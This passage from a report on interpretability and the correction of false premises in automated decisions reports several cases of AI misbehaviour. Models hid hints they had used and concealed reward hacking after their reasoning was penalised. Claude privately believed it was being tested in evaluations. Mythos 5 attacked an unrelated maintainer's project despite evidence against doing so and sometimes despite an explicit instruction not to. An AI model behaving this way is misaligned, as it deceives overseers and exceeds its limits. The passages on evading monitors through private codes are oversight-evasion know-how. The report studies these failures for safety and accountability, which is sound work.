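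A decoder can also make things up, as any language model can. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), also at Transluce, made a decoder's answers easier to check by limiting its input. An encoder compares the activations with a dictionary of 32,768 concepts and passes on only the 16 most active at each word. The decoder must answer from those concepts alone. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. They trained both parts to predict the next words of web pages, then trained the decoder further on the data about users. With enough training, it was about as accurate on age and gender as a decoder with access to the full activations.

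In one experiment, researchers asked a Llama model for a large prime number and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to claim it had used a clever mathematical trick. The decoder usually revealed the hint, although it worked best without the limit of 16 concepts. Removing the limit also more than tripled the decoder's success rate in one test of whether it could tell that a disguised request had tricked the model into giving dangerous instructions.

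The concepts are not always easy to understand. When the model assumed in one conversation that the user was a man, the relevant concepts included "the token 'Jeff'" and the name "Luis". A researcher can work out why they are there, but a user who clicked for an explanation would probably be puzzled.

### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained decoders to answer questions on any subject. It used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text ("Is this statement true?"), and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded activations. The last kind needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like.

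The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, where the oracle's own activation is h, the software adds the activation v from the other model, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then writes its answer as usual. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models had learned the user's gender and used it in their answers, but denied knowing it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that the oracles were right about the gender almost every time. This is good evidence that a decoder can find a premise that a model acts on but denies.

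Other secrets were harder to extract. In a word game where the model gave hints about a word without saying it, an oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. When asked directly, the open models answered such questions correctly over 80% of the time, so asking a model can work far better than decoding its activations, provided its answers reflect its beliefs.

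### Natural language autoencoders

These decoders depend on someone thinking of the right question. People who don't suspect that a model has taken a user for a Russian speaker won't ask a decoder about Russian. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model to describe activations without a question or any labels for what the activations mean.

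Their method uses two copies of the model they want to read. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only that description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by writing several descriptions and getting a higher reward for those that lead to a closer reconstruction. If a description leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstruction should be less accurate.

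The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't require the description to be readable or true, and without preparation the verbaliser wrote nonsense. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read pieces of text and imagined what a language model would be thinking at the end of each. This training got the verbaliser to write in plain English, and further training made its descriptions more informative.

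In one case, the method exposed a false premise about a user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The method's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. It seemed to be acting on the premise that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The user could have corrected the premise in one short sentence, but couldn't see it until the reply arrived.

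Editing a description can also change what the model does. In a small experiment, Claude Opus 4.6's instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A person could in principle correct a premise by editing a sentence about it, but the method isn't reliable enough yet. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", worked about half the time.

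### Models that believed they were being tested

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it will do something harmful in invented situations. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The results are only informative if the model behaves as it would in real use, so it matters whether the model believes the situation is real. A model can act on the factual premise that it is being tested without saying so.

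Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer, and in the researchers' example, its written reasoning never raised the possibility of a test. But a description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded 50 random points from each response and counted the response if any description indicated a test. They found signs of this belief in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test.

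Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of the belief in 16% of tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model held the belief, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect it. The measured rate rose when they pushed the activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting test questions to sound like requests from real users lowered the rate or left it unchanged. These results make it likely that the method detects something real, but they don't show that 26% is the true rate, since decoding more points in each response would have given a higher figure. The method also missed cases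 in the blackmail test, where it found the belief less often than the model openly stated it.

### Confident mistakes and blind spots

A tenant or user who reads a decoded premise needs to know how likely it is to be right. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles are often wrong and usually give an answer even when they have little information.

Torrielli and colleagues measured this with the word game, using four oracles and 6,000 questions for each method of estimating confidence. When an oracle wrote its single most likely answer, it named the secret word 22 to 43% of the time. The researchers then asked how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Trusting an oracle only when it claimed to be sure would not have helped. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence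 and actual accuracy, was between 0.56 and 0.78, where 0 is ideal.

There are better ways to estimate confidence. When the oracle had to choose from a list of the 20 possible words, it was right 53 to 65% of the time, and at least 90% of the more confident half of its answers were correct. This method would suit a question with a few known answers, such as whether the model thinks a user is a student. Without a list, researchers can ask the same question twenty times and see how often the answer recurs. But a person looking for an unknown error has no list of answers, and in an earlier test by Jakkli and colleagues, cited by Torrielli and colleagues, about half the free-text answers were too vague to check.

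Training an oracle on the model it will inspect can make it less accurate. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested this on models that were hiding a word such as "leaf" or "moon". In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models that hid a different word recovered it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. The word was still detectable inside this last group of oracles, but they had learned not to report it. With models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

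This is probably because the oracle learns to ignore anything that appears in every training example, since it doesn't help tell the examples apart. If a company trained an oracle on its own decision system, and that system treated every applicant as a credit risk, the oracle might be less likely to report that assumption than any other.

### False details in readable explanations

Natural language autoencoders make a different kind of mistake. Their descriptions often get the subject right but the details wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Another description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text it came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a "substantial rate", which hardly changed during training. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes,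 and trusting a detail more if it recurs in the descriptions from several points in the text.

That is sensible advice for a researcher, but corrections usually depend on details. Maria Lopez needs to know that the system attached a case from another city to her application. If she saw only a description of the text as being about a tenant with a history of eviction, the theme would be right, but she still wouldn't know what to dispute.

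Anyone can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but an invented claim about what the model was thinking is much harder to catch, and the reconstruction score helps little. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. A false description still scores well in training if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.

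Denamganaï (2026) proves this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose someone swaps the words "tenant" and "landlord" in every description, and has the reconstructor swap them back before it starts. If π is the swap, a description z becomes π(z), and the new reconstructor computes AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z). Every reconstruction and every score stays the same, but a human reader now gets tenants and landlords the wrong way round. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore can't show that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

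It is less clear how much this happens in practice. In an artificial setting where the truth was known, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. The share of claims the reconstruction relied on exceeded the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own autoencoders, where paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score. Denamganaï found a private code in one of two released autoencoders.

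Even without a code, the descriptions may not be much use for deciding what is true. Denamganaï took 96 real conversations for one open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 93 for another, Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that changed one or two claims. A second model then had to rank the true account first, using either the conversation itself or the autoencoder's description. Because some accounts look more plausible than others without any evidence, the score is a gain over guessing:

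gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

The judge gained 92 to 100% when it could read the conversation, but 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it had the description. Descriptions were much better for telling which of several conversations an activation came from, so they do carry information about the subject. The judge gained 19% with an activation oracle's answer, little better than with the descriptions, though Denamganaï asked the oracle one general question and did not show it the rival accounts.

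A supporter could fairly answer that nobody needs a decoder for facts they can find in the conversation. Denamganaï therefore also tested a question that couldn't be answered from the conversation, which was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. The researcher checked this by running each question again without the hint. A simple linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the autoencoder's readable English descriptions never mentioned the hint. A probe like TalkTuner's may be the better choice for checking a premise that someone already suspects.

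### Who can use these tools

Researchers can use all of these methods on open models, because anyone can download the models and record their activations. Choi and colleagues released their data and trained decoders, Karvonen and colleagues released their oracles, and Anthropic released its training code and autoencoders for several open models. People who can't program can try the autoencoders in a public demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, and the concept decoder in a public demonstration from Transluce.

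Some of these methods require a lot of computation. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model in 10 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, but training the autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took 16 such processors a day and a half. The autoencoder also generates around 500 tokens, or word fragments, about each activation, and there is an activation for every token the model reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to decode every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and an agent's transcript can easily exceed that length in one task.

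For closed models such as Claude, only the developer can normally record activations. Anthropic used its autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, which helped it find faulty training data. A user chatting with Claude can read its replies and inspect its stored memory, but doesn't see what its activations encode about the user.

Maria has even less access. She doesn't know which model the letting agency used. If the agency pays for a commercial model over the internet, it probably receives only text, so it has no activations to show her. If it runs an open model and has kept the exact input, an expert could rerun her application and decode the activations. But she would need the agency's cooperation, and none of the laws described earlier mentions activations. She could type her details into a public demonstration, but that would tell her about a different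 model, which hasn't been given the eviction record.

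## The case for putting the duty of accuracy on the decider

Even if Maria Lopez could get a description of the activations behind her rejection, she would still have to find the false claim in it and persuade the letting agency to reconsider. Sceptics of disclosure think this burden should fall on the agency, which chose the system, profits from it and can compare two dates of birth in seconds. They think the law should require the agency to verify the premises of a decision before it acts, and to pay for the harm if it acts on a false one.

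The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Similar reasoning applies to factual errors in automated decisions, which the decider can usually avoid most cheaply. An agency with thousands of applicants can build one check into its software and apply it to all of them. An applicant goes through the procedure once, without knowing the rules, and the people whom a wrong refusal would harm the most are often those with the least time to contest it.

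A right of correction may reward carelessness. If an organisation sends false demands for money to a thousand people and only two hundred contest them, it keeps whatever the other eight hundred pay. Each successful dispute also fixes only one case, while the rule that caused the error keeps producing more.

Existing law contains weaker versions of this duty. American screening companies must follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and the GDPR tells organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Sceptics want to rely mainly on duties like these, and much less on the people affected to correct errors.

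### Robodebt

Their best evidence is Robodebt, a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services started in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaged income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. The scheme's software compared two databases and calculated averages, without using a language model.

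Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the department, while employers reported longer-term totals to the tax office. If the two didn't match, the software prompted the recipient for an explanation. Without a satisfactory one, it divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

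Suppose Lena has a job from July to December, loses it, and claims a benefit from January to June. In this simplified example, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight. She may earn $200 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Her employer reports paying her $26,000 but mistakenly gives the whole tax year, July to June, as the period she worked.

| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
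|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | not claimed | $100 |

Lena received the benefit she was entitled to. The software uses her correct income of $26,000 but infers the false premise that she earned it evenly through the year, at $1,000 a fortnight. On that income, her benefit should have been $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $100. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $400 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,200 in total, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

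The inference would have been harmless for someone with a steady wage. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report on the scheme, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many recipients don't work standard full-time hours. Students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford had warned about the problem in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

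### Asking people to disprove a debt

Before Robodebt, the department's staff examined a person's file and could use legal powers to get information from employers. Robodebt largely replaced this work with an online form. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the Royal Commission's account of the change. The department gave recipients an income figure and period that might be wrong, and left them to supply details that contradicted it. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although nobody had told them at the time to keep the evidence.

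If they didn't succeed, the department raised a debt. It took repayments out of current benefits, sent debt collectors after former recipients and had the tax office withhold their refunds. The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money. It found that neither of the departments responsible had reviewed the whole scheme in response to these deaths.

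Robodebt is a difficult case for supporters of disclosure, because the department did contact people and offer them a chance to correct its information. But it asked them about the wrong claim. Lena would have seen a total of $26,000, which was correct. If she had confirmed it, the software would have averaged it to $1,000 a fortnight, and nobody would have asked her whether she had earned that amount in every fortnight. Supporters can fairly say that Robodebt shows the danger of hiding the decisive premise, not that people would have failed to correct it if they had seen it.

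Even if the department had plainly disclosed the averaging, hundreds of thousands of people would still have been left looking for old payslips. The department could have spared them that work by dropping this one calculation.

### The scale of the error and the Commission's findings

The first stage of the scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The department had previously reviewed only about 20,000 such files for each year. It could afford the expansion because recipients, instead of staff, now did the investigating in most cases.

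The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. During the case, the government admitted that debts based on averaged tax data had no proper legal basis.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission found that officials had good reason to know about the error. A pilot implied that about 60% of the planned interventions would produce probably inaccurate debts because they relied on averaging. Managers measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved, and a false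 debt would not have lowered either figure.

Officials also hid the premise from people who might have stopped the scheme. The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and said that how income was assessed would not change. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. The Commission found that two departments acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office, and that one of them concealed critical information and presented the scheme as lawful.

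In June 2026, Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), after evidence from the Royal Commission had led to the reopening of the first one. About 125,000 people will share $475 million (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), an average of $3,800 each. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

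This outcome supports the sceptics' claim that deciders should answer for their errors, but also shows a weakness in their remedy. The law already required better evidence than an average, but the department ignored that requirement for four years. The compensation came from public funds more than six years after the averaging stopped, which is probably too late to influence an official who needs to report savings this year.

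### Errors that stay in place after people find them

Robodebt continued for years after staff and outside experts had pointed out the error. Janet Freilich and Nicholson Price, two American law professors, argue in *Uncorrected* (2026) that the legal system produces information as well as rules and judgments, and that much of this information stays wrong even when the error is widely known. For example, builders put houses on flood plains that official sources mislabel, employers turn down applicants because of crimes the applicants didn't commit, and inventors rely on patents that contain falsified data.

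Freilich and Price trace the problem partly to weak procedures for correction, public and private, and partly to poor communication between institutions. For example, a court may correct a criminal record without the background-check company hearing about it. They also think the system relies too much on self-interest. A job applicant has a strong motive to clear her name, but little reason to look for other people whom the same company has confused with criminals. An inventor who spots false data in a patent can disregard it, but it may still mislead the next reader.

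This strengthens the sceptics' case, since it suggests that letting people report errors achieves little unless somebody has the job of fixing them. *When the use of bad data reveal a need for retraction* (Freilich, 2024) proposes that government databases formally retract false information, as scientific journals do. But the argument also means that a duty on the decider isn't enough. If Maria's agency carefully checks an eviction record against a court database that is wrong, it will confirm the mistake. Whoever maintains the database also needs a duty to correct it.

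### Human review and the fine on Uber

Another way to make deciders responsible is to require a person to review the system's decision. The reviewer can look for errors without waiting for the affected person to find them, at least if the review happens before the decision takes effect. Requiring people to request a review puts some of the burden back on them, and many don't know they can ask. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

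A reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends is reviewing in name only. In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch authority argued that reviewers need real power to overrule the system and must use it when a case calls for it. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) summarises the later guidelines, which require human intervention to serve a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic.

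Reviewers also need to see the evidence. According to the authority's draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), meaningful review is generally easy to organise for systems that follow simple rules and harder for machine learning, where a computer determines the link between input and output. Anyone with Lena's payslips and a calculator could have found the error in her debt. A letting agent who sees only "high risk" next to Maria's name can't tell that the rating relies on another woman's eviction, however much authority the agent has.

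Robodebt had human staff too, but a whistle-blower alleged in 2017 that managers did not let them check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. The whistle-blower also described instructions that made it harder for staff to correct errors. If that is right, managers kept staff from making checks that could have caught false debts.

Courts have found it difficult to decide how much human involvement is enough. Uber told a Dutch court that a specialised team investigated suspected fraud and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated a driver's account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* describes how the court accepted this as meaningful intervention in 2021. In 2023 an appeal court disagreed about several drivers, because Uber had not shown that its employees played more than a symbolic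 part.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case about drivers' accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the low ratings persisted. The authority found that this violated Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and that Uber violated Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the practice.

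The French regulator, CNIL, received the original complaint and cooperated in the investigation. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. It argues that a person was always involved in permanent deactivations and that the fine is disproportionate, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, as IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports. That number doesn't include drivers it suspended on suspicion of fraud.

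The fine is large enough to make other companies take human review seriously, if it survives the appeal. But it punishes Uber for leaving people out of its decisions and for telling drivers too little, and the published findings don't depend on whether any driver was innocent of fraud. A company could comply by having an employee consider each case carefully, yet still act on a false premise. Article 22 therefore lets regulators enforce a procedure that should catch errors, and a failure to follow that procedure is easier to prove than a breach of a duty to be accurate.

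### What the decider can't find out alone

Supporters of disclosure reply that deciders often lack the facts they need. Suppose a ride-hailing company's software flags a driver for taking a long route. The driver may have been inflating the fare, or a passenger may have asked to stop at a pharmacy. A careful reviewer with access to every record the company holds couldn't tell which, but the driver could easily explain.

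A duty to verify can also have bad side effects. If checking a doubtful record takes an hour, Maria's agency may reject her and let the flat to someone whose file raises no questions. To prevent this, the duty would have to cover refusals as well as acceptances, and Maria would have to know enough about her refusal to enforce the duty. An agency might also collect more data about every applicant to verify everything, which would reduce applicants' privacy and create more records that could be wrong.

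The stronger reply is that a duty of accuracy is hard to enforce if nobody outside the organisation can see what it took to be true. Robodebt lasted partly because officials kept income averaging out of the proposal to ministers and misled the Ombudsman. The Uber investigation began because 171 French drivers complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The fine came about six years after the first complaint, and might not have come at all without the drivers.

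Courts have sometimes ordered disclosure for this reason. EU Law Analysis (2021) describes a Dutch case about Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose software deducted money from drivers when it judged a ride invalid. The court held that the deductions significantly affected drivers and ordered Ola to explain the logic behind them. A driver who knows what makes a ride "invalid" can check whether the software judged a particular ride correctly. The explanation would also help a regulator or lawyer decide whether Ola was repeating the same mistake.

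### Combining the duty with disclosure

The two views conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest, and the Royal Commission recommended both. It wanted the department to document its data sources and the assumptions behind its compliance measures. This would give officials a reason to notice an assumption, such as that people's earnings are even, before they built a scheme on it. The Commission also asked the government to consider creating a body with the power to audit automated decisions, so that general errors could be found without relying on individual complaints.

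It also recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and that departments make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. Expert examination suits an error like income averaging, which one expert can find on behalf of everyone. It would not help Maria, because an expert examining the rule "refuse applicants with a recent eviction" could not tell whose eviction it was. Either she needs to see the record or the agency needs to check it.

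Like agents, deciders should check the available records first, then ask the person about the specific claim still in doubt. "Did you earn $1,000 in each of these fortnights?" is a much better question for Lena than "Did you earn $26,000?"

The main disagreement is over what should happen when the person doesn't answer. Under Robodebt, silence counted against the recipient, although a letter may go to an old address and a frightened person may not open it. Under the look-or-ask standard described earlier, silence leaves a premise as uncertain as it was before. The Commission similarly recommended that the department generally stop recovering a debt while it is under review or in dispute, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue. Sceptics would go further and require the department to prove the debt even if nobody disputes it. Disclosure would then give Lena a chance to help, but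 missing a letter would not make her owe $5,200.

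## Do the premises an agent states match the ones it acts on?

Asking Lena whether she earned $1,000 in each fortnight would have helped because the software calculated her debt from that figure. Anyone who read Robodebt's formula could see which premises a debt relied on. A language model has no such formula. If it rejects Maria Lopez and cites the eviction record, it may have rejected her because of that record, or it may have rejected her because of her postcode and then written a reason that sounded acceptable.

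Every proposal for showing people an agent's premises depends on whether the agent acted on the premises it states. If Maria corrects a premise that didn't affect the decision, the system will reject her again. She will have spent weeks disputing the wrong premise, and the agency may think it has dealt with her complaint. A premise can also affect a decision without being shown, as OpenAI admits may happen with ChatGPT's Sources list, and then nobody tries to correct it.

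### Changing one premise at a time

Researchers test this much as the agency could by deleting the eviction record and rerunning Maria's application, but they also check whether the explanation mentions the premise they changed. Because a model can respond differently to the same input, they need to run each version many times. If a is the action, φ the original premise and φ′ the changed one, the effect of the premise is

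Δ = P(a | φ) − P(a | φ′)

where P is the share of runs in which the model takes the action. Suppose the agency's system rejects Maria in 90 of 100 runs with the eviction record and in 10 of 100 without it. Then Δ is 0.8, and the record mattered a great deal. If it still rejects her in 88 runs without the record, Δ is 0.02, and correcting the record would do almost nothing for her.

| | The explanation mentions the premise | The explanation omits it |
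|---|---|---|
| **Changing it changes the action** | Maria can see what to correct | Maria doesn't know what to correct |
| **Changing it makes no difference** | Maria corrects the wrong thing | Maria loses nothing |

The test can miss a premise if another premise would have produced the same result on its own. If Maria also has a low credit score, and the system rejects anyone with either problem, removing only the record or only the score won't change the result. The agency would have to remove both. A file with no court search may also look incomplete, so it would be better to replace the record with a search that found nothing than to delete it.

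### Hints that models used but didn't mention

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early version of this test for *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks and added cues to the prompts that should not have affected the answers. For example, they arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always option A, or had the user suggest an answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models explained their answers step by step, but only one of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the bias.

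One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen", meaning the penalty area. Without the bias, the model explained that such a shot was part of football and answered correctly. When the pattern pointed to "implausible", it suggested that the phrase came from another sport. Any football fan could have corrected this false premise, but the model seems to have produced it to support an answer that the pattern had already determined.

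Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). These models write out long reasoning before they answer, which might have made them more open about their premises. The researchers added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so readers can't assume that a detailed explanation is complete.

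The same researchers also trained models in six set-ups with a planted flaw in the scoring, which rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the set-ups they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

All these models are old, and the hints were artificial. But a false entry in an applicant's file is much like those hints, since it is also a short piece of text that points towards an answer.

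### Stated reasons for ordinary choices

Models ought to ignore hints, so they may be especially likely to leave them out of their stated reasons. Freedman and Toni tested ordinary reasons instead. They asked models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high, and to name the attribute that mattered most. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two open models with 14 billion parameters, each with and without extended reasoning.

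To find out what the choices depended on, the researchers fitted a formula to each model's answers to 400 pairs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is how many levels better A is than B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight for that attribute inferred from the model's choices. In an invented example, β₀ is 0 and drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and safety, equal on adherence (how easily patients keep taking it) and two levels worse on durability. With weights of 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety and 0.6 for durability, the sum is 1.5 + 1.0 − 1.2 = 1.3, which gives drug A a 79% chance of being chosen. Efficacy contributes most in drug A's favour, so an answer of "safety" from a model that chose A would be wrong.

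The formula predicted 80% of choices on 100 new pairs, so the choices were far from random. The attribute the model named matched the formula's in 61% of cases, but usually only one or two attributes favour the chosen option, so a random guess would often match too. If the researchers drew the levels evenly and a model always preferred the option with more advantages, a random guess among those advantages would be right about 59% of the time.

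Match rates varied widely around the average. With extended reasoning, the attribute GPT-5-mini named matched the main one in 85% of its policy choices. Extended reasoning raised the match rate on every subject for three of the four model families, but Ministral's reasoning version matched less often than its ordinary version, only 42 to 46% of the time. Across the results, the stated reason differed from the main one in 42% of cases when two attributes contributed about equally, but in only 11% when one clearly dominated.

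When the formula and a model's stated reasons disagreed, the formula was usually the better guide to what had driven the model's choice. Freedman and Toni tested this by removing attributes in 314 such cases. Removing the attribute that the formula identified changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. The attributes the models named therefore probably affected some choices too, but part of that 36% may be chance, because the models' choices also varied somewhat when the researchers only reordered the attributes or repeated a question.

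### A training run that penalised written reasoning

A developer can accidentally make a model's stated premises less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, describes this happening in a small training run that was not part of any product. A penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task, for instance by writing code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer.

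Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. By the end of the run, terms related to hacking were 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking were 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working.

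Google compared this with a similar run done after it had hidden the reasoning so that the penalty could no longer affect it. Mentions of hacking stayed about the same in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the silence in the first. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because Google compared only one pair of runs and analysed the first after the fact instead of designing it as an experiment.

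The result matters for any company that shows premises to the public, because it will want them to look respectable. Suppose customers complain that a letting agency's system keeps citing applicants' postcodes. The vendor could train the model to leave postcodes out of its explanations, but the model might still use them. Applicants would then see a more acceptable list of premises with the important one missing.

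### When evidence changed the answer but not the action

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack an outside software project during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The model had stated that its target was a simulated character in the exercise. This premise was false, and the attack seemed to depend on it.

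Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested what the model would have done with correct information. They replayed the incident in a simulation, making up to 16 edits to the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task. The edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. The researchers then either let the model carry on or asked it directly whether an attack would be harmful and out of bounds.

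The evidence changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every observed run. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, though the model attacked despite it in 3 of 25 runs. People correcting an agent may therefore get better results if they also say what it should do, as in "This record isn't mine, so don't count it".

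Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

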